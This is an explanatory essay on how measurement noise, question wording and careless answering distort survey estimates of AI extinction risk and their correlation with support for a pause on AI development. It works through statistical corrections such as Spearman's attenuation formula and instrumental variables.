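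Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. Van Erven complained that it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how or when extinction would happen, or what the imagined AI could do.

Grace replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though not to the exclusion of everything else. The *FAQ* adds that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried, and that even rough guesses can disprove this. These are better reasons to ask the question than to rely on the exact number, as Grace acknowledges by calling the forecasts rough estimates.

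Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the outcomes question but not to the three wordings in the table, none of which requires people to suppose that such machines will exist. The point about careful analysis is harder to answer. Van Erven's point is the most relevant to policy preferences. Two researchers who both write 5% may have different disasters in mind, and a pause might prevent only one. But specifying the mechanism wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates, since the wording that came closest to naming one produced the highest.

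### A panel that uses small numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that answers new questions every few weeks or months. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly.

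| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, means that about half of the experts gave that answer or a lower one, so they were willing to go below 1%, unlike most people in general surveys. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave an even lower answer, 0.01%, for an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2030. The LEAP medians also rise with later dates and faster progress, as they should. It's therefore hard to believe that most of these experts use 1% or 5% as a catch-all for anything unlikely, though none of this shows that their numbers are accurate.

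Question wording caused a problem even with this panel. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (November 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had instead asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" from three descriptions as the best match for what had happened.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway. The average share of the panel that this expert should expect is

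0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

An expert who predicts the most likely result would answer 10%, and one who misreads the question as asking for a probability would answer 20%. All three answers can come from the same belief. After readers pointed out the problem, one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability.

The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Its staff defended the question itself because they can check a prediction about a future vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also noted that the question was one of many, and the critics accepted that the mistake didn't invalidate the rest.

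Readers also objected that the "slow" description already assumed a lot of progress. One co-author replied that some respondents thought instead that the "slow" scenario had already come true. So even among experts who read the same long description, some thought it described the present, and others might have thought it was far off.

### Stable numbers, different deadlines

Long discussion doesn't seem to shift experts' estimates much. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger described a project with 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. If they had held their estimates as loosely as the graduates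 seem to have held theirs, we'd expect that much discussion to have changed them. But the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the rest of the field may be easier to sway.

The two groups were much closer when asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, which included the loss of at least half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. If the worried group is much keener on a pause now, a survey with a deadline of 2100 would show a strong link between beliefs about AI risk and policy views. A survey with a distant deadline and a broader definition would not, because the two groups would give similar answers.

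None of these studies had experts give a probability as a percentage and then again as "1 in X", and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a test. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants than for the public, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Grace and colleagues likewise suggest that quantitative training might partly protect AI researchers. Both guesses are reasonable, but the forensic clinicians also had established views about violent patients. AI Impacts already assigns its extinction wordings at random, so it could run this test by adding a "1 in X" version to its next survey, with and without a list of rare events.

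## How much can noise weaken a correlation?

Some people who write 5% for AI extinction believe exactly that, some mean "probably not", and some have no view. We expect this to weaken the correlation between extinction estimates and policy preferences. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman derived a formula for how much random error weakens a correlation. It takes a lot of random error to hide a strong link, but real survey answers can break the formula's assumptions in ways that weaken the correlation more than the formula predicts, or that make a link look stronger than it is. The reliabilities and true correlations in the examples here are illustrations, not measurements.

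### Spearman's formula

Suppose a person's extinction estimate *X* is their belief *T* plus a random error *e*, and their answer to a policy question *Y* is their real preference *U* plus a random error *f*:

*X* = *T* + *e* and *Y* = *U* + *f*.

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The covariance is the average product of two variables' distances from their means. Multiplying out the covariance of the two answers gives four terms:

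cov(*X*, *Y*) = cov(*T*, *U*) + cov(*T*, *f*) + cov(*e*, *U*) + cov(*e*, *f*).

If the errors are unrelated to beliefs, to preferences and to each other, the last three terms are zero. The answers then have the same covariance as the beliefs and preferences behind them.

The standard deviations do change, because random error spreads the answers out. The variance of *X* is the variance of *T* plus the variance of *e*. Reliability, *r*<sub>X</sub>, is the share of that total that comes from *T*, so

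SD(*X*) = SD(*T*) / √*r*<sub>X</sub>,

and likewise for *Y*. Dividing the unchanged covariance by these larger standard deviations gives the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*<sub>X</sub> × *r*<sub>Y</sub>).

If the true correlation is 0.5, the extinction estimate has a reliability of 0.5 and the policy question one of 0.8, we'd observe

0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.32.

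If we again compare two random respondents, the one who thinks extinction is more likely actually favours a pause more strongly about 67 times in 100. In the survey, the one with the higher estimate gives the higher rating only about 60 times in 100. Even if beliefs completely determined policy preferences, so that the true correlation was 1, the correlation in the survey would be only 0.63.

Interviewing more people would pin down the 0.32 more precisely, but it wouldn't close the gap. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same result and makes this point about sample size. A larger sample does help if we only want to know whether there is any link at all. *A standard for test reliability in group research* argues that extra participants can compensate for unreliable measures in that kind of test. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, we'd need roughly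 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 times as many people to detect the link as easily as with perfect measures.

Noise can make a strong correlation look weak. In *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, biologists used Spearman's formula to correct for experimental noise and concluded that the amount of messenger RNA in yeast cells largely determines the amount of protein. The biologists could repeat their measurements, but most surveys collect each respondent's extinction estimate only once.

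### How unreliable would extinction estimates have to be?

We can also run the formula backwards. If we assume a true correlation and know the observed one, the reliability that the extinction estimate would need is

*r*<sub>X</sub> = (observed / true)² / *r*<sub>Y</sub>.

If the policy answers have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.1 if the probability answers had a reliability of (0.1 / 0.5)² / 0.8 = 0.05. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with the same policy reliability.

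| True correlation | To observe 0.1 | To observe 0.2 | To observe 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Not possible |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The top right cell isn't possible because noise in the policy question alone would bring 0.3 down to 0.27.

A reliability of 0.05 is extremely low. It means that 95% of the variance in the estimates is noise. Of two people picked at random, the one who really thinks extinction more likely would give the higher number only about 57 times in 100. In the 2018 survey of American online workers, typed estimates had a standard deviation of 16 points. If their reliability were 0.05, the respondents' real beliefs would have a standard deviation of only 3.6 points.

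The required reliability is so low because the observed correlation is proportional to the square root of each measure's reliability. Halving the reliability of one measure reduces the correlation by only 29%. For noise in one measure to cut the correlation to a fifth, that measure's reliability has to fall to a twenty-fifth of its original value.

The table also shows that the amount of noise needed to explain a weak correlation depends on the true correlation we assume. An observed correlation of 0.2, close to the 0.19 from the 2018 survey, requires a very noisy question if the true correlation is 0.7, but only a mediocre one if it's 0.3. So anyone who blames a weak correlation on noise should say how strong they think the true correlation is, and why.

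### When some people's numbers mean nothing

The formula assumes that a person's error is unrelated to their belief. This is reasonable for someone who wavers between 5% and 10%, but not for someone who ignores their belief and writes down whatever number comes to mind. Their number will probably be too low if they think extinction very likely and too high if they think it nearly impossible.

Suppose 40% of respondents answer like this, and that their numbers happen to have the same distribution as everyone else's. Suppose also that their policy preferences are as varied as everyone else's, and that the policy question measures them perfectly. The covariance is an average over all respondents. The 60% who report their beliefs contribute the full amount, and the other 40% contribute nothing on average. The standard deviations haven't changed, so

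observed correlation = 0.6 × true correlation.

A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.30, which is weaker than the attenuation formula predicts. If we asked everyone again and the 40% made up new numbers, the two sets of estimates would correlate at 0.6. With 0.6 as the reliability, the formula predicts 0.5 × √0.6 ≈ 0.39. If each of the 40% instead repeated their first made-up number, the estimates would look perfectly reliable and the formula would predict no weakening, but the observed correlation would still be 0.30.

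*More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) cites estimates that 3% to 46% of respondents answer carelessly, with 8–12% typical of research samples. In the paper's own study, 1,112 Turkish university students filled in a questionnaire about sustainable development, and about 11% chose a different answer on an item that told them to choose "Neutral".

If 11% of respondents gave meaningless extinction estimates of the kind just described, a true correlation of 0.5 would fall only to about 0.45. If the policy measure had a reliability of 0.8, about 78% would have to give such estimates for the correlation to fall to 0.1. Ordinary carelessness therefore can't produce enough meaningless estimates to weaken the correlation that much. But attention checks only catch people who don't read the question. Joan, who read it carefully and wrote 5% because it seemed a safe answer,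 would pass.

### Shared answering habits

So far the meaningless numbers have been unrelated to the same people's policy answers. But if people have a habit of answering different questions in the same way, that habit can create a correlation. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* distinguishes careless people who choose answers at random, which weakens correlations, from those who give the same answer to every item, which can strengthen them. Ertuna and colleagues describe a similar problem with people who tend to answer near the middle of every scale.

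In an invented sample of 1,000 respondents, the attentive 90% give extinction estimates with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. They rate their support for a pause on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The other 10% click the middle of both scales, 50% and 5. Their effect on the correlation depends on how popular the pause is among the attentive respondents.

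| Correlation among the attentive 90% | Pause is popular (their mean is 7) | Pause is unpopular (their mean is 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

When the pause is popular, people who click the middle reduce a real correlation of 0.3 to almost zero. They make the link look stronger when the pause is unpopular, because their support is then above average. If a tenth of the sample answers this way, they can therefore distort the correlation far more than the same number of people answering at random.

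We can add a term to the attenuation formula for errors that are related to each other. If *q* is the correlation between the errors in the two answers, and both errors are still unrelated to beliefs and preferences, then

observed = true × √(*r*<sub>X</sub> × *r*<sub>Y</sub>) + *q* × √((1 − *r*<sub>X</sub>) × (1 − *r*<sub>Y</sub>)).

If the true correlation is 0.5, the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, and the errors correlate at 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.32 + 0.16 ≈ 0.47. The correlated errors add nearly as much as unreliability removes, so a researcher could easily conclude that the measures were excellent. If the true correlation were 0, the same correlated errors would produce an observed correlation of 0.16.

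Correlations between two sets of agree–disagree statements are especially prone to this problem, as we saw with the correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI down. A typed percentage and a policy rating are less alike in format. In the Turkish study, careless students seem to have weakened the questionnaire's correlations with related scales, which became modestly stronger once the researchers removed those students. Ertuna and colleagues had expected this, partly because the other scales used different response formats. Careless answers would probably also weaken correlations with typed extinction estimates more often than they inflate them, unless many people click the middle of both scales.

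### Shifted and skewed percentages

Some distortions change everyone's estimate but leave people in the same order. We can describe them with *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance has odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. Suppose one way of asking the question multiplies everyone's odds by ten, and another divides them by ten. The table applies each change separately to the percentages from the five invented respondents from earlier.

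| Respondent | Support for a pause | Original estimate | Odds × 10 | Odds ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 2 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Beth | 4 | 1% | 9.2% | 0.10% |
| Carlos | 3 | 2% | 16.9% | 0.20% |
| Dana | 7 | 10% | 52.6% | 1.1% |
| Erik | 6 | 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| *Ordinary correlation* | | *0.58* | *0.81* | *0.52* |
| *Rank correlation* | | *0.80* | *0.80* | *0.80* |
| *Correlation using log-odds* | | *0.84* | *0.84* | *0.84* |

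The five people are in the same order in every column, so the rank correlation doesn't change. Their *log-odds* (the logarithm of the odds) all move by the same amount, so the correlation between log-odds and support doesn't change either. The ordinary correlation does change, because the gaps between the percentages change. In the original answers, Erik is 40 percentage points above Dana, who is 10 above Amir. Multiplying the odds by ten moves Dana well away from the bottom three and brings the five plotted points much closer to a straight line.

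Even without a shift, then, the same five people give a correlation of 0.58, 0.80 or 0.84, depending on how we treat the percentages. None of these is simply the right one. Log-odds have some appeal because of the condition for a worthwhile pause, *p* × *d* × *L* > *C*. If we take logarithms, it becomes

log *p* + log *d* + log *L* > log *C*.

On a log scale, going from 0.1% to 1% strengthens the case for a pause by the same amount as going from 1% to 10%. This scale is probably more sensible than raw percentages if people's views of the costs and benefits also differ by large factors. For small probabilities, log *p* and the log-odds are almost the same.

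But log-odds can't handle an answer of 0%, which 34% of people gave in the 2018 survey, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Researchers have to replace each 0% with a small number, and the number they choose can change the result a lot. In base-10 log-odds, 50% is at 0 and 1% is at about −2. If we replace 0% with 0.5%, those answers are at −2.3, just below the 1% answers. If we replace it with one in a million, they are at −6, and the gap between 0% and 1% becomes twice as large as the gap between 1% and 50%. With that choice, the third of the sample who answered 0% would dominate the result.

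Ranks avoid that decision, but *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the attenuation formula is only approximate for rank correlations, while it is exact for ordinary correlations with independent errors. The question's reliability also depends on the scale. Someone who changes their answer from 0.001% to 1% between two interviews barely affects the reliability of the raw percentages but greatly lowers the reliability of the log-odds. The formula therefore requires reliability to be measured on the same scale as the correlation.

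### Noise in a regression

Researchers usually go beyond a single correlation. Elsey and Moss, for example, used regression to hold people's other views of AI fixed. In such a regression, noise in one answer can make a different answer look important.

Suppose belief in extinction is the only thing here that drives support for a policy, with a true correlation of 0.5. People who think extinction likely also tend to expect general harm from AI, with a correlation of 0.6, but expecting harm has no effect of its own on support. It still correlates with support at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, because both are connected to belief in extinction. Now suppose the survey measures expected harm and support perfectly, but the extinction estimate has a reliability of only 0.4. Its correlations shrink by a factor of √0.4, or about 0.63:

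- extinction estimate and support: 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.32
- extinction estimate and expected harm: 0.6 × 0.63 ≈ 0.38
- expected harm and support: still 0.30

Putting these into the formula for a regression with two predictors gives standardised coefficients of

(0.316 − 0.30 × 0.379) / (1 − 0.379²) ≈ 0.24 for the extinction estimate, and

(0.30 − 0.316 × 0.379) / (1 − 0.379²) ≈ 0.21 for expected harm.

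With perfect measurement, the regression coefficients would be 0.5 for belief in extinction and 0 for expected harm. The regression attributes part of the association to expected harm because expected harm contains information about people's real belief in extinction that is missing from their noisy estimates.

| Reliability of the extinction estimate | Coefficient for extinction | Coefficient for expected harm |
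|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Below a reliability of 0.36, expected harm gets the larger coefficient, even though it has no effect. A researcher who saw the last row would reasonably conclude that general pessimism about AI matters more than beliefs about extinction. In practice, the question about harm would be noisy too. If both questions had a reliability of 0.4, the coefficients would be about 0.29 and 0.12, which is less misleading but still wrong.

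The error can also go the other way. If only expected harm drives support, and it is the badly measured variable, the two coefficients swap, and belief in extinction has a coefficient of 0.21 despite having no effect on support. So if a survey finds coefficients of about 0.2 for both, we can't tell whether support depends on belief in extinction, expected harm or both. With 2,444 people, the number in Elsey and Moss's poll, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.02, so both would be highly statistically significant.

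Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) examined this second version in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, as it should. But when they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, the analysis wrongly found that ice cream sales predicted deaths.

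They consider a reliability of 0.4 fairly typical for a single question in psychology. A scale of six similar questions usually has a reliability of about 0.8, which implies about 0.4 for each question.

Larger samples make the problem worse. Researchers normally accept a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the actual chance when a control variable fully explains the link between a predictor and an outcome but is measured with noise. The second column below shows the control variable's true correlation with both the predictor and the outcome.

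| People | True correlations | False finding at reliability 0.4 | At reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

More data strengthens the evidence that the predictor adds something to the regression, but the predictor adds something only because the control variable was a poor measure of what it was meant to control for.

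The same thing can happen with two questions that measure a single attitude. If the attitude correlates at 0.5 with an outcome, and two questionnaires each measure it with a reliability of 0.8, both will look like separate influences in more than 65% of samples of 300. The overlap between different worries suggests that belief in extinction and expected harm might both partly measure general unease about AI, and finding a significant coefficient for each wouldn't rule that out.

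Noise therefore makes Elsey and Moss's results harder to interpret. The link between extinction beliefs and support for a pause remained after they added controls, but it could partly reflect worries their other questions didn't measure. The link with support for an FDA-style regulator wasn't robust, but that could be because answers to the extinction question were noisy and the controls absorbed some of the effect of extinction beliefs.

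### Can noise make a published correlation larger?

A link found with poor measures isn't necessarily stronger in reality, though researchers sometimes assume it must be. Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman criticized this assumption in the 2017 article *Measurement error and the replication crisis*. Gelman (2017) explained in an interview about the article that when a noisy study produces a statistically significant result, that result is more likely to exaggerate the real effect, and sometimes even has the wrong direction.

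This doesn't contradict Spearman's formula, which describes the average over all possible samples. Journals and news reports tend to favour significant results, those that would come up less than 5% of the time if there were no link. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.15 and both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the measured correlation will average 0.12 across samples, but every significant positive result will be at least 0.28. A researcher who corrects such a result for unreliability gets at least 0.35, more than twice the true correlation.

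Critics objected to how Loken and Gelman presented the argument. In *Deconstructing ‘Measurement error and the replication crisis’*, Haslbeck showed that adding random error always moves the underlying correlation toward zero, whatever the sample size, and that their claim about inflation depends entirely on selecting significant results. After corresponding with them, Haslbeck accepted that this was what they meant.

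Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023) goes further and disputes that noisier measures exaggerate published correlations more. It describes a simulation in which two laboratories study the same true correlation of 0.15, with 50 people per study, and publish only significant results. One laboratory's outcome measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the other's has a reliability of 0.5. Out of 10,000 attempts each, the first got 1,435 significant results and the second 1,106. When the published correlations were compared in pairs, the more reliable measure gave the larger one 51% of the time, which is practically no difference. The noisier measure did give more exaggerated results for unstandardised effects, such as the number of points by which support rises for each extra point of estimated risk.

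The critics seem right about correlations, but Loken and Gelman's practical warning still holds, since both laboratories published figures that were far too high. Its importance for AI surveys depends mostly on sample size. With 395 people, as in the 2018 survey, a correlation needs to reach only about 0.10 to be significant, and with 1,099 people, as in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, about 0.06. Selection for significance could hardly have produced a correlation of 0.60 in a sample that large.

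Field's survey of 111 AI experts is more vulnerable. Its diagram leaves out any link below 0.25, much as a significance test would filter out weak results. If two beliefs would correlate at 0.15 in a very large survey with the same questions, they would still reach 0.25 in about one in seven samples of 111 people. Some links in the diagram may therefore be weaker than they look, and the ones Field singles out as the strongest would probably shrink somewhat in a new sample.

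## How repeatable are extinction estimates, and can the noise be corrected?

We can use Spearman's formula to correct for attenuation as well as predict it, but only if we know how reliable the answers are. The most useful figure would be the correlation between the same people's extinction estimates a few weeks apart, but nobody appears to have published it. The nearest evidence comes from polls in which people gave an estimate, read an argument and then estimated again.

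### An estimate, an argument and another estimate

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, if humanity develops it. They answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range such as 5–25%. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again.

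The first answers in the main round had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. When asked again, 65% of people gave the same answer, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. For the real arguments, answers rose by an average of only about 1.3 percentage points.

Random error should push about as many answers down as up, while a persuasive argument should mostly push them up. If all the falls were noise, noise probably caused a similar number of rises, so the arguments moved only about 5% of participants. This estimate is rough because a weak argument can make someone less worried, so some of the falls may not be noise. The argument that did worst at raising estimates cited experts who put the risk at around 5%. Readers of the results noted that most people had started above that, so they had a reason to lower their estimates.

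One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production, presented to participants as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and participants rated it the third most compelling. A reader suggested that people may have rated it as a good argument about music, which would explain the rating. Another participant's response is harder to explain, because they rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

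In the first, much smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. After the pollsters removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. If a short list of objections was enough to reverse the overall direction, few people probably had settled beliefs.

The response format also affected the answers. People who clicked buttons gave substantially lower first estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. People with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which is surprising because a change of a few points usually stays within one button's range. People with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to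 hit the same number twice. A visual scale may therefore reduce the number of 50s, as it did in the Dutch experiment, but add some random error.

### Sixty-five percent unchanged isn't a reliability of 0.65

The share of people who repeat their answer doesn't tell us the correlation between the two sets of answers. If both sets have the same spread,

retest correlation = 1 − (variance of the changes) / (2 × variance of the answers).

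Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and, as in the main round, 20% of people raise their answer and 15% lower it. The correlation between first and second answers is 0.99 if everyone who changes moves by 5 points, 0.83 if they move by 25 points, and about 0.65 if they pick new numbers unrelated to their first ones. AI Impacts put the individual answers online, so anyone could calculate the actual correlation.

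Even the real correlation would be hard to interpret. The argument may have changed some people's beliefs, which would lower the correlation without any random error. But people also answered twice in one sitting, and many could remember their first number and repeat it, which would raise the correlation. Joan, who wrote 5% because it seemed a safe answer, can easily write 5% again to be consistent.

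When people repeat a remembered number, they repeat its error too. Suppose a question has a true reliability of 0.5, and half of the participants, whatever they believe, just copy their first answer. The retest correlation will be

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

Memory makes the answers look more reliable than they are, so the correction is too small. A researcher who uses a reliability of 0.75 to correct an observed correlation of 0.25 gets 0.25 / √0.75 ≈ 0.29. With the true reliability of 0.5, the result would be 0.25 / √0.5 ≈ 0.35.

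The before-and-after survey at Harvard has the same problems, though an hour-long event replaced the short argument. Kestin and Soares found that 61% of the audience chose the same range both times, and most of the others chose a higher one after the event. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. If each of those nine had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving up would have been about 1 in 500. Noise is therefore a poor explanation, and a better one is persuasion or social pressure to agree with the speaker, which Kestin and Soares also mention.

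Only 40% of these newcomers kept the same answer, compared with 75% of those who had heard a great deal and 80% of the ten self-described experts. People who know the subject may give more reliable estimates, or they may have heard the arguments before.

### Answers that contradict each other

Pollsters can also check whether a person's answers to different questions are consistent. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, asks samples of 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a 2026 update, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers are "obviously self-inconsistent".

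Discussing the 24% result, the Existential Risk Observatory's author added that many people gave a number for extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. The author therefore prefers the list of three events to an explicit probability, though trends over time were usually similar with both.

It's unclear how common these contradictions are, and some may not be real contradictions. Someone who leaves AI off the list and then gives it a 20% chance of causing extinction may not have thought of AI until the second question mentioned it. But if someone says AI poses no extinction risk and also gives it a 20% chance, at least one of those answers doesn't reflect what they believe.

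### How well do other survey answers repeat?

To isolate noise, a retest has to come late enough for people to forget their first answer and soon enough that few of them have changed their minds. *Measurement properties of the Danish version of the Awareness and Beliefs* repeated questions about cancer after two to three weeks and excluded anyone who said their views had changed. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* had participants score the same proposals twice, two weeks apart. The second time, it removed the numbers from the scale and left only words such as "exceptional", which made it harder to copy a remembered score.

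The best evidence on how repeatable survey probabilities are concerns people's own survival. *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations* (De Bresser, 2019) compared two surveys that asked the same Dutch people how likely they were to live to ages such as 75 or 90. They typed a percentage in one survey and chose a number from 0 to 10 in the other. Half of the pairs of surveys were no more than a week apart. The correlations between the two answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, depending on the respondent's sex and the age asked about. If the two formats are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation equals the reliability of each format.

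About 20% of the paired answers were identical, compared with 65% in the AI Impacts polls, although the 0–10 scale made many exact matches impossible. De Bresser calculated that 61–77% of the pairs were compatible after allowing for rounding. This is a generous test that counts 55% in one survey and 100% in the other as compatible, because someone might round anything above 50% up to 100%. Under the stricter assumption that each person rounds all their answers in a similar way, 32–46% were compatible.

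The format also shifted some averages, but people who gave higher answers in one format tended to give higher answers in the other. Men aged 65 to 73 gave themselves, on average, a 41% chance of reaching 85 when they typed a percentage and 53% when they used the 0–10 scale, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.58.

Extinction estimates are probably less repeatable than this. People know their own health and how long their parents lived, but have nothing similar to go on for AI. In the Dutch panel, 98–99% of people who answered all the survival questions were logically consistent, meaning they never gave themselves a better chance of reaching a later age than an earlier one. Only about 80% were consistent when the same panel answered questions about their future pension income.

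Answers to other single questions are a little less repeatable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.47 between the answers 3,712 Americans gave in 2007 and 2009 when asked how much financial risk they would take. A financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some had probably changed their minds. In a Berlin study, people twice rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.54, and a third of them changed their rating by at least two points. A reliability of about 0.5 therefore seems a reasonable guess for a single extinction estimate, though it may be too high.

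A different question format might give more reliable answers. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate on a certain date. In the probability format, people divided 100% among five ranges. In the quantile format, they gave the values that they thought the exchange rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the fifth at 0.26 for the probability format and 0.58 for the quantile format.

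These correlations are between accuracy scores, which also depend on how events turn out. A person could report their beliefs perfectly both times and still score well the first time and badly the second. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, a poor forecaster who gave an extreme probability could get a perfect score by luck when the outcome was unexpected, so the scoring may account for part of the gap. The quantile format also confused some people, who gave five values that didn't rise in order.

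Extinction is an event rather than a quantity, so the closest equivalent would be to ask for the year by which its probability will reach, say, 5%. People who think the probability will never get that high couldn't name a year. AI researchers also gave quite different forecasts for machine abilities depending on whether the question fixed the year and asked for a probability or fixed the probability and asked for a year, so a more repeatable answer wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

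### Ask twice and divide

If a pollster can get two answers from each person, the simplest correction is to run the attenuation formula backwards. Suppose 400 people type an extinction estimate and rate their support for a pause. Two weeks later they choose a range for the chance of extinction, from "under 1 in a million" to "over 1 in 2". The invented results are:

- typed estimate and chosen range: correlation 0.40
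- typed estimate and support: correlation 0.20
- chosen range and support: correlation 0.20
- support rating: reliability 0.80

The 0.40 serves as the reliability of each extinction answer, so the corrected correlation is

0.20 / √(0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 0.35.

This assumes that both formats measure the same belief equally well, and that the errors in the two answers are independent of each other, of the belief and of the support ratings. It also assumes that beliefs didn't change during the two weeks. If they did, the 0.40 is too low and the correction is too large.

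Correcting the correlation makes it larger but no more certain. With 400 people, the 95% confidence interval for the raw correlation is about 0.10 to 0.29. After the same division, it becomes about 0.18 to 0.52, and the true uncertainty is greater still because the reliabilities are also estimates. If those estimates are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1. A pollster also can't assume the reliability of 0.6 from the Dutch survival questions, because reliability depends on the question and on how much the people in the sample differ.

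### Use one answer to filter the other

In the same survey, people whose chosen range is one standard deviation higher have typed estimates that are 0.40 standard deviations higher on average, and their support for a pause is 0.20 standard deviations higher. Support therefore rises by

0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

standard deviations for each standard deviation of the typed estimate. An ordinary regression on the typed estimate would give only 0.20. Economists would say that the chosen range is an *instrument* for the typed estimate. The calculation uses only the part of the typed estimate that the range can predict, and if the errors in the two answers are independent, that part contains none of the typing noise.

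The 0.50 is a slope, so we can't compare it directly with a correlation. Because noise inflates the standard deviation of the typed estimates, the standard deviation of people's real beliefs is only √0.40 ≈ 0.63 times as large. If we multiply 0.50 by 0.63 and then divide by √0.80 to allow for noise in the support ratings, we get 0.35 again.

The economists Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv developed a fuller version in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019). They use each answer as an instrument for the other and combine the two estimates, so the researcher doesn't have to choose which answer is the instrument. When they applied their techniques to replications of three classic experiments, the results changed substantially.

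Instruments are most useful when the researcher also wants to control for other views. A noisy extinction estimate can make expected harm from AI look important when it isn't. If the survey asks about each belief twice, the researcher can use instruments for both and largely avoid this problem, though this takes a large sample if the beliefs are closely related.

### When the errors are related

Both corrections fail if the two extinction answers contain the same error. Suppose some people type 5% to mean "it could happen", and two weeks later choose the range containing 5% to mean the same thing. Their answers then agree because of the shared error. If this accounts for 0.15 of the 0.40, the reliability is only 0.25, and the true slope is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

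Errors can also link the second extinction answer to the policy answer. If the pollster replaces the ranges with an agree–disagree statement and measures policy support the same way, people who agree with every statement will raise the correlation between the two answers.

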